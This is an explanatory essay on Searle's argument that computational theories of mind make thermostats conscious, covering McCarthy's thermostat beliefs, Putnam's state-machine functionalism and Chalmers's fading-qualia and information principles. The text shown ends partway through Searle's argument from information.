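# Searle's objection that computational theories of mind make thermostats conscious

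## What is a state-machine theory of mind, and what would it mean for everything to be conscious?

Computational theories of mind hold that anything running the right computation has a mind, whatever it is made of. The American philosopher John Searle argued against these theories in work from 1980 to 2013. One of his objections was that they must be false because they imply that minds are everywhere. A thermostat takes in a temperature and responds to it by a rule, a stomach takes in food and transforms it, and with enough effort someone can describe even the molecules of a stone as stepping through a program. Searle argued that if computation is all it takes to have a mind, then all of these things have minds.

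How much damage this does depends on which theory Searle is attacking and on what "mind" means in the conclusion.

### Experience and intentionality

The word "mind" covers at least two things that the debate often confuses. One is experience, or phenomenal consciousness, such as the sting of a scraped knee or the taste of chocolate. *What is it like to be a bat?* (Nagel, 1974) gave the formula that most philosophers still use: an organism has experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Nagel picked bats because hardly anyone doubts that they experience something, even though no human can imagine how it feels to navigate by sonar.

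The other is intentionality, which means being about something and has little to do with intending. Searle (1980) defined it in a footnote to *Minds, Brains, and Programs* as the feature of certain mental states that directs them at objects and states of affairs in the world. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for coffee is about coffee. In the same footnote, he excluded undirected anxiety and depression, though there is something it is like to wake up anxious about nothing in particular.

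That is already a case of experience without intentionality. The reverse case is more contentious, but Nagel thought it at least coherent to ascribe functional or intentional states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. If he was right, proving that thermostats have beliefs would not settle whether they experience anything. Searle took his thermostat example from *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), in which the computer scientist John McCarthy said that thermostats can have beliefs. That is a claim about intentionality, so concluding that thermostats are conscious requires a further premise, for instance that only things capable of experience can believe anything.

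### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, and that its material is irrelevant. Searle (1997), in *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, called the view "utterly implausible", but he explained it about as clearly as its defenders have. He compared mental states to clocks and carburettors. A clock is anything that tells the time, and a carburettor is anything that mixes air and fuel for an engine. Either can be made of brass, plastic or any other material that works.

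Functionalists treat beliefs the same way. Suppose rain outside Searle's window causes him to believe that it is raining. That belief, together with his desire not to get wet, causes him to pick up an umbrella. For a functionalist, this pattern of causes and effects is all there is to the belief. Anything that plays the same role in the same pattern is also a belief that it is raining, whether it consists of neurons firing, voltages in a computer or, in Searle's example, green slime in a Martian. Philosophers call the whole pattern the system's functional organisation.

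The umbrella example also helps explain why functionalism caught on. Behaviourists had tried to define each mental state by the behaviour that goes with it. But someone who believes it is raining will carry an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, and someone who wants to stay dry will carry one only if they believe umbrellas work, so every definition of one mental state had to mention another. Functionalists avoid this circle by defining all the states at once, as positions in a single network that connects to the outside world through stimulation and behaviour.

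Their other rivals were the identity theorists, who held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Putnam (1975) argued against them in *The nature of mental states*, a reprint of a 1967 paper. He pointed out that an identity theorist about pain has to find one physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all enter when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could enter. The same has to hold for hunger and every other psychological state, so the theory is false if even one state that octopuses and mammals share has a different physical-chemical basis in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there was such a state. His argument relies on multiple realizability, the idea that physically different things can be in the same mental state.

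Putnam's alternative is the original state-machine theory of mind. A finite-state machine is an abstract device with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of present state and input. Putnam used a probabilistic automaton, a slightly richer device whose table gives the probabilities of the next states and outputs. The table specifies only how the states lead to one another and how they connect with sensory inputs and motor outputs, not what the states are physically.

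Putnam then proposed, as an empirical hypothesis, that being able to feel pain is having an appropriate kind of functional organisation, and that a creature organised that way is in pain when and only when it receives certain inputs. He suggested that the organisation would have to include something like a set of preferences and an ability to learn from experience, along with sensors that normally signal damage to the body. The painful inputs would rank very low in the preferences. To exclude swarms of bees, he added that nothing counts as a single feeler of pain if it divides into parts that each have the right organisation on their own.

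So the first state-machine theory did not hand out minds to everything with a state table. It could hardly have done so, since Putnam remarked in the same paper that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. (He later turned a much stronger relative of that remark, a theorem about objects such as rocks, against his own theory.)

### Some computation, or any computation

Computational functionalism here means the view that running the right computation is sufficient for having a mind, including experience. Searle called its extreme version Strong AI, which holds that the brain is a computer and the mind is a program running on it.

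Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that "the right computation" can mean producing the right output for each input, or doing so by the right method. Two programs may sort the same list into the same order by different steps, and on the stricter reading only one of them might count. They also note that a computational theory need not identify experience with computation. David Chalmers, the philosopher who became one of Searle's main targets, holds that experience is something beyond the physical facts, but that a law of nature attaches it to the right organisation. Searle's objection threatens both kinds of theory, because both treat the right computation as enough for experience.

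Far more turns on the difference between *some* computation and *every* computation. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, states the computational thesis as a claim about a class: there are certain automata such that anything implementing one of them has a mind. Write I(s, c) for "system s implements computation c" and M(s) for "system s has a mind". With the class cut down to a single member for simplicity, the thesis is

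∃c ∀s (I(s, c) → M(s)),

that is, there is a computation that gives a mind to whatever runs it. The much stronger claim is

∀c ∀s (I(s, c) → M(s)),

that every computation does. Someone can accept the first and think the second ridiculous, much as someone can think that some arrangements of metal fly without expecting it of a frying pan.

The converse claim, that the computation is necessary for a mental state, is easy to mistake for the thesis. In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Kleiner (2024) infers from Putnam's definition that any system capable of feeling pain must be able to carry out a particular computation. Someone could accept this and still hold that the computation isn't enough without flesh and blood, in which case thermostats pose no problem. Searle's objection applies only to the claim that the computation is sufficient.

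### A thermostat as a state machine

A thermostat might turn the heater on when the room is below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and leave it as it was in between. Such a thermostat has two states, heating and idle, and three inputs, so its table has six entries, each giving the next state.

| Present state | Below 19° | 19° to 21° | Above 21° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | Heating | Heating | Idle |
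| Idle | Heating | Idle | Idle |

The heater runs in the heating state and stays off in the idle state.

The room starts the evening at 22 degrees, with the thermostat idle and the heater off. The thermostat stays idle as the room cools to 20, then switches to heating at 18. It is still heating when the room warms back to 20, and it returns to idle at 22. At 20 degrees the heater was off while the room was cooling and on while it was warming, so what the thermostat does depends on the state it is already in as well as the temperature. In that minimal sense, it has an internal state. The sequence of states at these five readings (idle, idle, heating, heating, idle) is the trace of that run.

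In *What is functionalism?*, Block (1996) asks what it is to be in a given state of a two-state machine that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of signals. He answers that the machine's table exhausts the nature of the state. By the same reasoning, for a thermostat to be in the heating state is for it to have two states, P and Q, that meet the following conditions, and to be in P now. The heater runs in P and not in Q. The device switches from P to Q when the room is above 21 and from Q to P when the room is below 19, and otherwise stays in its current state. Functionalists think that a definition of pain would have this form but be vastly longer.

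The connections to the heater and the room are essential to the definition. If we swap "heating" with "idle" and "below 19" with "above 21", the table does not change. An air conditioner that starts above 21 degrees and stops below 19 therefore has the same abstract pattern of transitions. P is a state of heating only because it is linked to a heater and to the temperature.

A physical thermostat implements this table if its physical conditions can be paired with the table's entries so that those conditions cause one another as the table specifies. In an old-fashioned model, a strip made from two metals bends as it warms, because one metal expands more than the other, and the bending opens or closes an electrical contact. A small magnet holds the contact until the strip pulls hard enough, so the contact stays as it is between 19 and 21 degrees. The closed contact is paired with heating, the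 open contact with idle, and ranges of temperature at the strip with the three inputs. Whenever the contact is open and the strip is below 19 degrees, for instance, this causes the contact to close.

All six entries have to hold in this way, including those that never come up. Chalmers calls such requirements strong conditionals, which state what the system would do whenever it was in a given state, even one it never enters. Suppose a thermostat hangs in a hot room all July and never switches on the heater. A dummy with its contact glued open would behave the same way that month. But if the room had dropped to 15 degrees, the real thermostat would have switched on the heater and the dummy would not, so only the real one implements the table. Block makes the point with a bucket of water. Someone could shout "one" at the bucket twice, each time pairing its condition with a state of the odd-and-even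 machine and the heat it gives off with an answer. The bucket still would not be counting, because the pairing covers only what happened and does not fix what the bucket would have done with a different input.

Metal parts, a microchip, or a caretaker with a thermometer, a switch and the six rules on a card could all implement the table. This is another example of multiple realizability, and nobody finds this one mysterious.

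McCarthy allowed the thermostat three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. These correspond to the three inputs (the columns of the table), not to the thermostat's two states. A thermostat that "believes" the room is OK may have the heater on or off. That alone doesn't rule them out as beliefs, since Putnam also tied pain to a set of inputs, provided the rest of the table was right. But the thermostat's table contains nothing that resembles learning, so it would not qualify for pain by Putnam's criteria.

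### Minds everywhere

Panpsychism here means the view that experience is present throughout nature, including in very simple things. Its defenders usually claim less than the literal doctrine that everything has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* explains that a panpsychist may hold that the fundamental particles in a rock have some extremely basic experience while the rock as a whole has none. Most contemporary panpsychists also attribute only experience, not thought, to fundamental particles such as electrons.

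The results that Searle drew from computational theories are different in kind, because they concern whole objects such as thermostats. If a rock implements every finite-state machine, and some finite-state machine suffices for a human mind, then the rock has a human mind, which is more extreme than anything panpsychists usually defend. Conscious thermostats would not amount to panpsychism on their own, since the world might contain millions of them and still be mostly without experience.

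Searle's argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which rejects a premise because it leads to an unacceptable conclusion. In mathematics that conclusion is usually a contradiction, so the premise must be false. "Thermostats are conscious" is very hard to believe but not logically contradictory, so a defender of computational theories can either deny that the theory implies it or accept it and try to explain why it sounds so absurd.

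Searle and others also argued against functionalism by imagining an enormous system of beer cans, or the whole population of China, arranged to copy the organisation of a human brain, and asking whether it could feel pain. That system's organisation is as rich as a brain's, and only its material is odd. The thermostat raises a different problem because it has so little organisation. A functionalist who grants that the beer cans feel pain can still deny that a thermostat does, since the table describing it has only six entries.

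Three arguments lead from computational theories of mind to the conclusion that minds are everywhere. The simple-machine argument is that devices like thermostats really do implement small tables, and a theory of mind has no principled way to require anything bigger. The second argument relies on universal realizability, Searle's name for the claim that any sufficiently complex object can be described as running any program. A wall or a rock would then run whatever computation the theory requires for a mind, however demanding the theory is. The information argument ties experience to information rather than to programs, and information is present wherever one physical difference causes another.

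## Why did Searle object to thermostats with beliefs?

The simple-machine argument goes back to 1980, when Searle, a Berkeley philosopher, attacked Strong AI with a thought experiment now called the Chinese room. In it, Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back, going only by the symbols' shapes, and his answers pass for a native speaker's. He is running a program for understanding Chinese but understands none of it, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

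Searle brought up the thermostat while answering an objection to this argument. He quoted one sentence from McCarthy about thermostats having beliefs, but McCarthy's full position was more careful than that sentence.

### McCarthy's rules for ascribing beliefs

McCarthy had two standards for when people should use mental words for machines. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict its behavior or repair it. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is straightforward but hardly useful, because its workings are simple and well known. It is much more useful with a large computer system, because even someone who has the complete program usually can't observe the system's state, and simulating it might take a billion times too long. If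 the system rejects a job, "it believes the user's quota is exhausted" may be the best description available.

He also set conditions on which beliefs to ascribe. Write B(s, p) for "the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s". Each way of filling in B is a proposal about everything the machine believes, and McCarthy judged whole proposals rather than single beliefs. The beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another, respond sensibly to observation and be as consistent as possible. If some of them express goals, the machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve those goals. Fewer beliefs are better, too. Suppose that B₁ ascribes only beliefs that B₂ also ascribes,

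∀s ∀p (B₁(s, p) → B₂(s, p)),

but not the other way round. If B₁ accounts for all the same behaviour and changes of state, McCarthy preferred B₁. A stone that doesn't change or behave therefore gets no beliefs at all, since there is nothing for them to account for.

McCarthy admitted that these criteria are vague, but he doubted that they would allow radically different answers for any system of practical interest. He compared the problem to solving a cryptogram. Codebreakers never prove that their solution is unique, but they almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short.

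His thermostat works like the one in the table above. He gave it three beliefs (too cold, too hot, OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. The beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and lead to actions that serve the goal, so the proposal passes. He also said that the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, that it doesn't believe that it believes anything, and that we need not say it understands the concept of "too cold".

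McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to understand them, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. He did see a modest benefit, since the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, however they measure temperature. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Both were right, and the fault was a stuck valve. Talking about beliefs let him distinguish whether the system had misread the temperature or couldn't act on a correct reading.

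In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, one of his BBC Reith Lectures, Searle (1984) recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed the same three, and Searle told his listeners he admired McCarthy's courage.

### The stomach argument

In 1980, Searle was answering the systems reply, which grants that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system of man, rules and paper does. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, defended a version of this reply. He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out Dr. Jekyll, and argued that Hyde knows no Chinese but Jekyll understands it if certain other conditions are met. McCarthy (1990), in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium*, summarized the objection as a claim that Searle confuses the mental qualities of one process with those of another process that the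 first is interpreting.

Searle's first answer was to let the man memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The system then contains nothing that isn't in the man, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle also ridiculed the idea that a man and some water pipes could jointly understand what neither understands alone. Donald Walter, a brain researcher at UCLA, countered with the example of a thermostat. Neither the bimetallic strip nor the furnace keeps a room within temperature limits alone, but together they do. This shows that a whole can do what none of its parts can, but not that the Chinese-speaking system understands anything. Anyone can check a room's temperature with a thermometer, whereas Searle and his critics disagreed about what would count as a check for understanding.

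Searle's second answer was that the systems reply leads to an absurd conclusion. He took its reasoning to be that there must be understanding in him because he has a certain sort of input and output with a program in between. But his stomach also has an input and an output, and at some level of description it processes information and runs any number of programs, so it would have to understand something too, as would his heart and liver. Since nobody wants to say that, he concluded that having an input, an output and a program isn't a good reason for crediting anything with understanding.

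Searle expected people to reply that the Chinese system handles information while the stomach only handles food. He answered that, to the man, the Chinese contains no information either, just meaningless squiggles. The programmers outside treat the squiggles as information, and they could treat his food the same way. It also wouldn't help to say that beliefs affect thinking but not digestion, since the man's beliefs can upset his stomach.

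But defenders of Strong AI claimed only that the right program would suffice, which is the ∃c claim from the previous section. A stomach that runs a program for breaking down food is a counterexample only to the ∀c claim, that every program suffices. In his 1990 notes, McCarthy ruled out even some conversation programs, such as Eliza, which looks for certain words in a sentence and rearranges the sentence into a reply.

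Searle had two ways to close this gap. He could say that the stomach also runs the Chinese program under a sufficiently creative interpretation. His remark about treating lunch as information points that way, but this answer needs universal realizability, a much bigger claim than that stomachs process food. Or he could say that nobody has a good reason to single out the Chinese program. The only reason he could find was that it passes the Turing test, meaning its answers are indistinguishable from a person's, and whether passing is enough was the point in dispute. That is a fair complaint about the systems reply, but it also weakens the stomach argument. Stomachs don't pass the test, so anyone who trusts it has a reason, good or bad, to credit the Chinese system with understanding and not the stomach.

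### "The mind is everywhere"

Searle argued that if Strong AI is to be a branch of psychology, it has to explain what makes minds mental, so it must distinguish systems that have minds from systems that don't. He also argued that the difference must lie in the systems themselves. If it depended only on the observer, anyone could decide to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

Searle thought that if McCarthy is right and the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the sense that people do, then so do most of the other machines in the room, including the telephone, the adding machine and the light switch. In that case "the mind is everywhere", he wrote. Strong AI would then have no hope of explaining what distinguishes the mind from thermostats and livers, which is what people had wanted to know.

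Searle grants for the sake of argument that thermostats have beliefs, and says that this would be fatal to Strong AI's claim to be a science of the mind. That leaves open whether Strong AI is true, because a theory could be correct about which things have beliefs and still be useless for explaining what is special about minds.

Searle said he was making his other claim "without argument". He held that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He did ask readers to think about what real beliefs are like. They can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and he thought a thermostat could have no such beliefs. But McCarthy had never suggested that a thermostat could be superstitious, and it isn't obvious that something needs the whole human range of beliefs to have one.

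Searle thought science was unlikely to overturn the claim that thermostats lack beliefs in the way it overturned the idea that tables are solid. Physicists learned new facts about tables, whereas the relevant facts about thermostats are already well known. To establish that thermostats had beliefs in our sense, he argued, we would have to discover something like a nervous system in them. This argument will persuade people who already agree with him that minds depend on the causal powers of brains, but computational theorists don't agree with that. Some AI researchers did share his view of thermostats. Roger Schank, whose story-understanding programs were Searle's main example of Strong AI, wrote that he did not attribute beliefs to thermostats, car engines or computers, though he thought most of his colleagues disagreed.

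Our intuitions about thermostats might be wrong, so a person could reject the claim that thermostats obviously have no beliefs. Someone who does so could still worry that a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats explains too little.

### Limiting cases and the intentional stance

McCarthy replied that he had never meant that telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. Ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when the ascription meets his conditions and is the best way to express what someone knows about the system. Thermostats sometimes qualify. For example, an adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child already knows what it is to be fooled and can use that knowledge to predict what will happen. McCarthy also had a point about being misread, because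 his original sentence was about "most machines capable of problem solving performance", which does not describe a light switch.

McCarthy included thermostats among the things that have beliefs for the same reason that mathematicians include 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody needs a number system to deal with empty sets or sets with one member, but the system works better when it includes those cases. His later article *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero.

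The comparison partly answers the worry about explanation. Arithmetic covers both one and a billion without confusing them. Similarly, McCarthy could distinguish people from thermostats by how many beliefs they have, whether they reason from one belief to another, and whether they have beliefs about their own beliefs. He could not offer a single line between the mental and everything else, and he didn't want one, because he preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time. He argued in 1983 that if we define a mind by most of the qualities of human minds, we will conclude that present machines have no minds, and we will lose whatever help our everyday psychology might have given us in understanding them.

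Searle's demand that the difference lie in the systems themselves is harder for McCarthy to meet. A child may need the idea of belief to predict what a thermostat will do, while an engineer who knows about its metal strip does not, even though the thermostat is the same. In his response to the commentaries, Searle accused McCarthy of confusing intrinsic intentionality, such as a politician's belief that he can win an election, with observer-relative ascriptions. He thought we talk about thermostats as if they had beliefs because we designed them to serve our purposes. McCarthy's criteria might leave it to us whether to bother ascribing beliefs to a thermostat, but they do limit which beliefs we can ascribe.

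The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this middle position further. His *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. Realists think having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, an objective matter of fact about what is inside a person, while interpretationists think it is more like having style. Dennett wanted to keep part of each view. His account relies on three ways of predicting things, which McCarthy summarised in 1983. We take the physical stance when we predict a thing's behaviour from its parts and the laws they obey. We take the design stance when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven because that is what it is for, without knowing whether it contains gears or circuits. We take the intentional stance when we ascribe beliefs and goals to something and expect it to act rationally on them.

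For Dennett, having beliefs means behaving in ways that we can predict reliably and extensively by taking the intentional stance. Although we choose whether to take the stance, that choice doesn't determine whether its predictions come true. This criterion excludes Searle's example of a hurricane, since calling a hurricane rational won't help anyone forecast its path. But it doesn't provide the intrinsic difference Searle wanted, because it depends only on what a system does, not how it does it.

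Dennett took the intentional stance towards a thermostat, describing it as closing its switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees and wants it to be at 65. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested a stricter test. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that it wants food therefore picks out a pattern that its chemistry would not reveal. A thermostat does badly on this test because the bending of one strip explains all of its switching. McCarthy could repeat his point that the same beliefs fit thermostats with quite different mechanisms, but that is a reason to describe the whole class this way and only a weak reason to credit any particular thermostat with beliefs. Someone can therefore accept most of Dennett's approach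 and still agree with Searle about thermostats.

### From belief to experience

So far all of this concerns belief. McCarthy did include consciousness in the list of qualities that people may legitimately ascribe to machines, but he ascribed each quality separately, and his thermostat got only its three beliefs and a goal. Getting from there to experience takes the extra premise mentioned earlier, which is the second step here:

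1. Thermostats have beliefs.
2. Only things capable of experience have beliefs.
3. Therefore, thermostats are capable of experience.

Searle accepted the second premise. In 1979 he wrote that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional states, though he admitted that he didn't know how to demonstrate this. By his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he had turned this claim into his Connection Principle. Paul Churchland explained in the London Review of Books that the principle restricts genuine intentionality to states that are conscious or that could become conscious, for instance through memory or prompting. Searle used it to reverse the argument above, reasoning that because thermostats have no conscious states, their states only behave *as if* they were about something.

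McCarthy can accept that thermostats have beliefs and reject the second premise, because none of his criteria for belief mentions experience. Searle could object that this isn't what "belief" means when we talk about people. But if the word already implies a capacity for experience, McCarthy's criteria no longer support the first premise, that thermostats have beliefs. The argument works only against someone who thinks meeting McCarthy's criteria is enough for belief and also accepts Searle's link between belief and experience.

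Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, noted in his commentary that the choice of mental state matters a great deal. He was hardly bothered by the claim that a computer knows something, but found it a little harder to accept that it believes something and much harder to accept that it feels rage or pain. Searle answered that he could have made his case against Strong AI with pains and tickles, but preferred to attack it where its defenders thought it was strongest. When Searle returned to the thermostat in 1997, he was criticizing Chalmers, whose theory was about experience from the start.

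## How did Searle argue that Chalmers's theory makes thermostats conscious?

In March 1997, Searle reviewed *The Conscious Mind* (Chalmers, 1996) for the New York Review of Books. The book has a section called "What is it like to be a thermostat?", and Searle thought a theory that led to this question must have gone badly wrong. Two months later, in *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (Chalmers and Searle, 1997), the two argued about whether Chalmers held the view Searle was ridiculing. Chalmers then posted a longer reply on his website.

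McCarthy had said that thermostats have three beliefs, while Chalmers considered whether they might have three experiences and no thoughts. Searle therefore no longer needed a premise linking belief to experience, but he had to show that Chalmers's theory implied that thermostats are conscious.

In the book, Chalmers defended at length a law that connects experience with functional organisation. He also offered, as speculation, a principle that connects experience with information.

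### Nonreductive functionalism

Chalmers holds that experience goes beyond the physical facts, a view philosophers call property dualism. He argued for it by claiming that a world could, without contradiction, be physically identical to ours even though nobody in it experiences anything.

Searle objected that such a world would need different laws of nature. Pigs could fly under different laws too, he argued, but that doesn't make flying nonphysical. Chalmers answered that the right comparison is a world with every particle where it is in ours but with no flying, and that that world is contradictory. Searle replied that if consciousness is a physical feature of brains, then removing it is also a physical change, so Chalmers had assumed what he wanted to prove. Either way, property dualism doesn't determine which things have experience, so a property dualist could think that only mammals do.

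Chalmers holds nonreductive functionalism, the view that, by a law of nature, systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. It is "nonreductive" because, for Chalmers, experience accompanies the organisation but is not identical to it.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) specifies a functional organisation by listing its components, the possible states of each, and how each component's next state and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and inputs. Two systems have the same organisation only if they match in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do. They must also be in matching states at the time. Otherwise, your sleeping twin might share your organisation and so, by Chalmers's law, have your waking experiences.

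Write O(s) for the organisation of system s at a given moment and E(s) for its experience at that moment, with E(s) = ∅ if it has none. The law, which Chalmers called the principle of organisational invariance, is then

∀s ∀t ((E(s) ≠ ∅ ∧ O(s) = O(t)) → E(t) = E(s)).

Chalmers accepted that if one system is experiencing something, any other system with the same organisation is experiencing something exactly similar, even if it consists of beer cans or the population of China.

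### The fading-qualia argument

Chalmers's argument for the law is itself a reductio. He supposes that the law is false, and that a robot with silicon chips for neurons could have exactly his organisation and yet experience nothing. He then imagines a series of systems between himself and the robot. In the first, one of his neurons is replaced by a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. In the next, two neurons are replaced, and so on until none are left. The organisation stays the same throughout, so every system in the series behaves as Chalmers would.

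In Chalmers's thought experiment, he is at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, with a throbbing headache. The robot is at the same game but experiences nothing, so the experience must disappear somewhere in the series of cases between them. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, could eliminate all of this rich experience. Chalmers thought this very unlikely, because the fundamental laws that we know of don't contain jumps like that.

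The alternative is that the experience fades. Chalmers imagined a system halfway along, called Joe, who sees only a tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red and feels the mildest twinge instead of a headache. Joe still exclaims about the bright uniforms and complains about his head, because his organisation determines what he says. He is conscious and rational, and his cognitive mechanisms are working properly, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers found this implausible too. He concluded that the experience probably never faded, and that the robot is conscious.

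Chalmers called this a plausibility argument rather than a proof. He also distinguished Joe from ordinary cases of fading. When people fall asleep, their experience dims, but so does their ability to tell things apart and talk about them. Joe's experience dims while his functioning stays the same.

### Does the argument beg the question?

Searle had described a similar operation in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. As surgeons replace more and more of your brain, you realise that you are going blind. You want to cry out that you can't see anything, but you hear your own voice say that there is a red object in front of you. In this version your beliefs about your experience are true, but they no longer control what you say.

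Chalmers answered that nothing in the patient's brain could produce these new beliefs. His remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and Searle surely didn't think the chips were producing the horror. The patient's thoughts would have to change from "Nice basketball game" to horror at his condition even though his brain processed information in the same way.

In his review, Searle didn't discuss this reply. He said that the fading-qualia argument "just begs the question", and asked readers to imagine a robot that behaves as if it were conscious but lacks the brain processes that cause consciousness. Such a robot would have the organisation without the experience, and he thought Chalmers hadn't shown it to be impossible. But Searle was only restating the view that Chalmers was arguing against. Chalmers agreed that we can imagine the robot, but argued that anyone who thinks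 it could exist has to accept that someone like Joe could exist too.

In May, Searle made a better point about the word "notice". Chalmers held that many mental words have a weak sense, which concerns only how a state functions, and a strong sense, which requires experience. Subliminal perception, for instance, is perception only in the weak sense. Searle argued that when Chalmers says a subject could never notice a change in experience, he can mean only that the change wouldn't affect how the subject functions. Their dispute was about whether conscious noticing always accompanies that kind of functioning.

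This does identify the premise the argument depends on, that what people believe about their experience can't change while their organisation stays the same. But Chalmers argued for that premise by saying that the brain has no room for the new beliefs. Someone who thinks that real beliefs require consciousness, and that consciousness requires the right biology, can still reject the premise. They then have to accept that swapping neurons for chips that do the same job could change what someone believes without changing how anything in the brain works.

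Chalmers put more weight on a companion argument about "dancing qualia", in which someone has a neural circuit, a silicon copy of it, and a switch between the two. If the material mattered to experience, flipping the switch could turn their experience of red into blue and back again without their noticing. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) argues that this argument has a gap that nobody can close. Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* relies partly on the assumption that consciousness is associated with vagueness. That could matter because Chalmers describes Joe as definitely conscious of a faint pink, whereas a halfway system might be neither clearly conscious nor clearly not.

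Searle also offered a real-life counterexample, Guillain-Barré syndrome. Some patients are so paralysed that doctors take them for unconscious, although they are awake and terrified. Searle said that these patients have the wrong functional organisation and are conscious anyway. Chalmers replied that his law is about systems with the *same* organisation, and that he had never claimed that people who function differently from us are unconscious. Searle then argued that the patients behave just like unconscious people and so have the same functional organisation. But Chalmers is right that functional organisation includes what goes on inside the head, and far more goes on inside a terrified patient's head than an unconscious person's. Searle had himself described functionalism as a theory about causes and effects within a system.

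### From the same organisation to any organisation

A thermostat also functions differently from us, so we can't use the law to determine whether it has experience either. Similarly, all copies of a novel contain the same story, but that doesn't mean every book contains one, since copies of a phone directory are also alike and contain no story.

To get conscious thermostats, stomachs and stones, Searle needs something like

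∀s (E(s) ≠ ∅),

which says that every system has some experience. This doesn't follow from organisational invariance. Suppose that human brains and their exact functional duplicates are the only things that experience anything. Each duplicate has the same experience as its original, so the law holds, but thermostats and stones experience nothing. Chalmers's (1995) manuscript of *The Conscious Mind* gives an even more extreme example. Taken alone, the law is compatible with the idea that his own organisation is the only one in the universe that gives rise to experience.

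Chalmers didn't believe that, and he thought a variant of the fading-qualia argument made it unlikely. We could gradually change a conscious person's organisation instead of what the person is made of. If the person stayed rational and kept mostly the same beliefs about their experience, it would be strange for the experience to disappear. So organisations similar to a conscious person's probably come with experience too.

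We can't keep repeating this step all the way down to a thermostat, because the argument depends on a rational subject who would be badly wrong about their experience if it faded. If we simplify the system enough, it no longer has any beliefs about its experience, so it can't be wrong about that experience. Experience could then fade along with the functioning, as it does when someone falls asleep.

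Chalmers therefore stated his conclusion as a law for "certain" functional organisations. He also limited his defence of Strong AI to the ∃c claim from earlier, and added that this defence did not rely on his suggestions about panpsychism.

### A difference that makes a difference

Chalmers didn't think organisational invariance could be a fundamental law, because he expected fundamental laws to be about simple things and the organisation of a brain is enormously complicated. He wanted something simple that was also independent of material, and he suggested information.

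Chalmers adapted his notion of information from Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication in 1948. In this sense, a state carries information because it is one of several possible states, and the information need not be *about* anything. Chalmers called the set of possible states, together with the differences between them, an information space. A state from a space of n possibilities carries log₂ n bits.

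Physical things realise information spaces through their effects. Chalmers borrowed Gregory Bateson's description of information as a "difference that makes a difference". A light switch can be in infinitely many positions, but the light is only on or off. All the positions that turn the light on count as one information state and all the others as another, so the switch carries one bit relative to the light.

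The thermostat described earlier also carries one bit relative to its heater. Its contact can close in countless slightly different ways, but the heater responds only to whether the contact is open or closed. Chalmers gave his thermostat three states, for heating, cooling and doing nothing, so it carries log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6.

Experiences form information spaces as well. Colours as we experience them vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system also analyses light along three axes. Chalmers thought it natural to suppose that the same space is realised both physically and in experience. On this basis, he proposed the double-aspect principle in his 1995 paper *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. It holds that information, "or at least some information", has a physical aspect and an experiential aspect.

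Chalmers first came to the idea by asking why people find experience so hard to describe. When someone sees red, the parts of the brain that produce speech have no access to the wavelengths of the light or to the firing of neurons in the visual system. They receive only the colour's position in the three-dimensional space. If you asked such a system how red differs from green, it could say little more than that they are different. So information seems to explain why we talk about indescribable qualities, and Chalmers thought the qualities themselves might also depend on it. This argument is suggestive for brains, but it concerns information in systems that make judgements about their own states. A thermostat makes no such judgements, so the argument gives us little reason to expect it to have experience.

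### Searle's argument from information

Searle's argument in the March review has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consciousness arises from functional organisation.
2. Functional organisation gives rise to consciousness in virtue of information.
3. Information is everywhere.
4. Therefore, consciousness is everywhere.

Searle illustrated the third premise with rain, which contains information in Chalmers's sense because it changes the ground it falls on. He then listed things that would have to be conscious, including thermostats, stomachs, the Milky Way, various systems inside any stone, and many systems inside his own brain that he knew nothing about.

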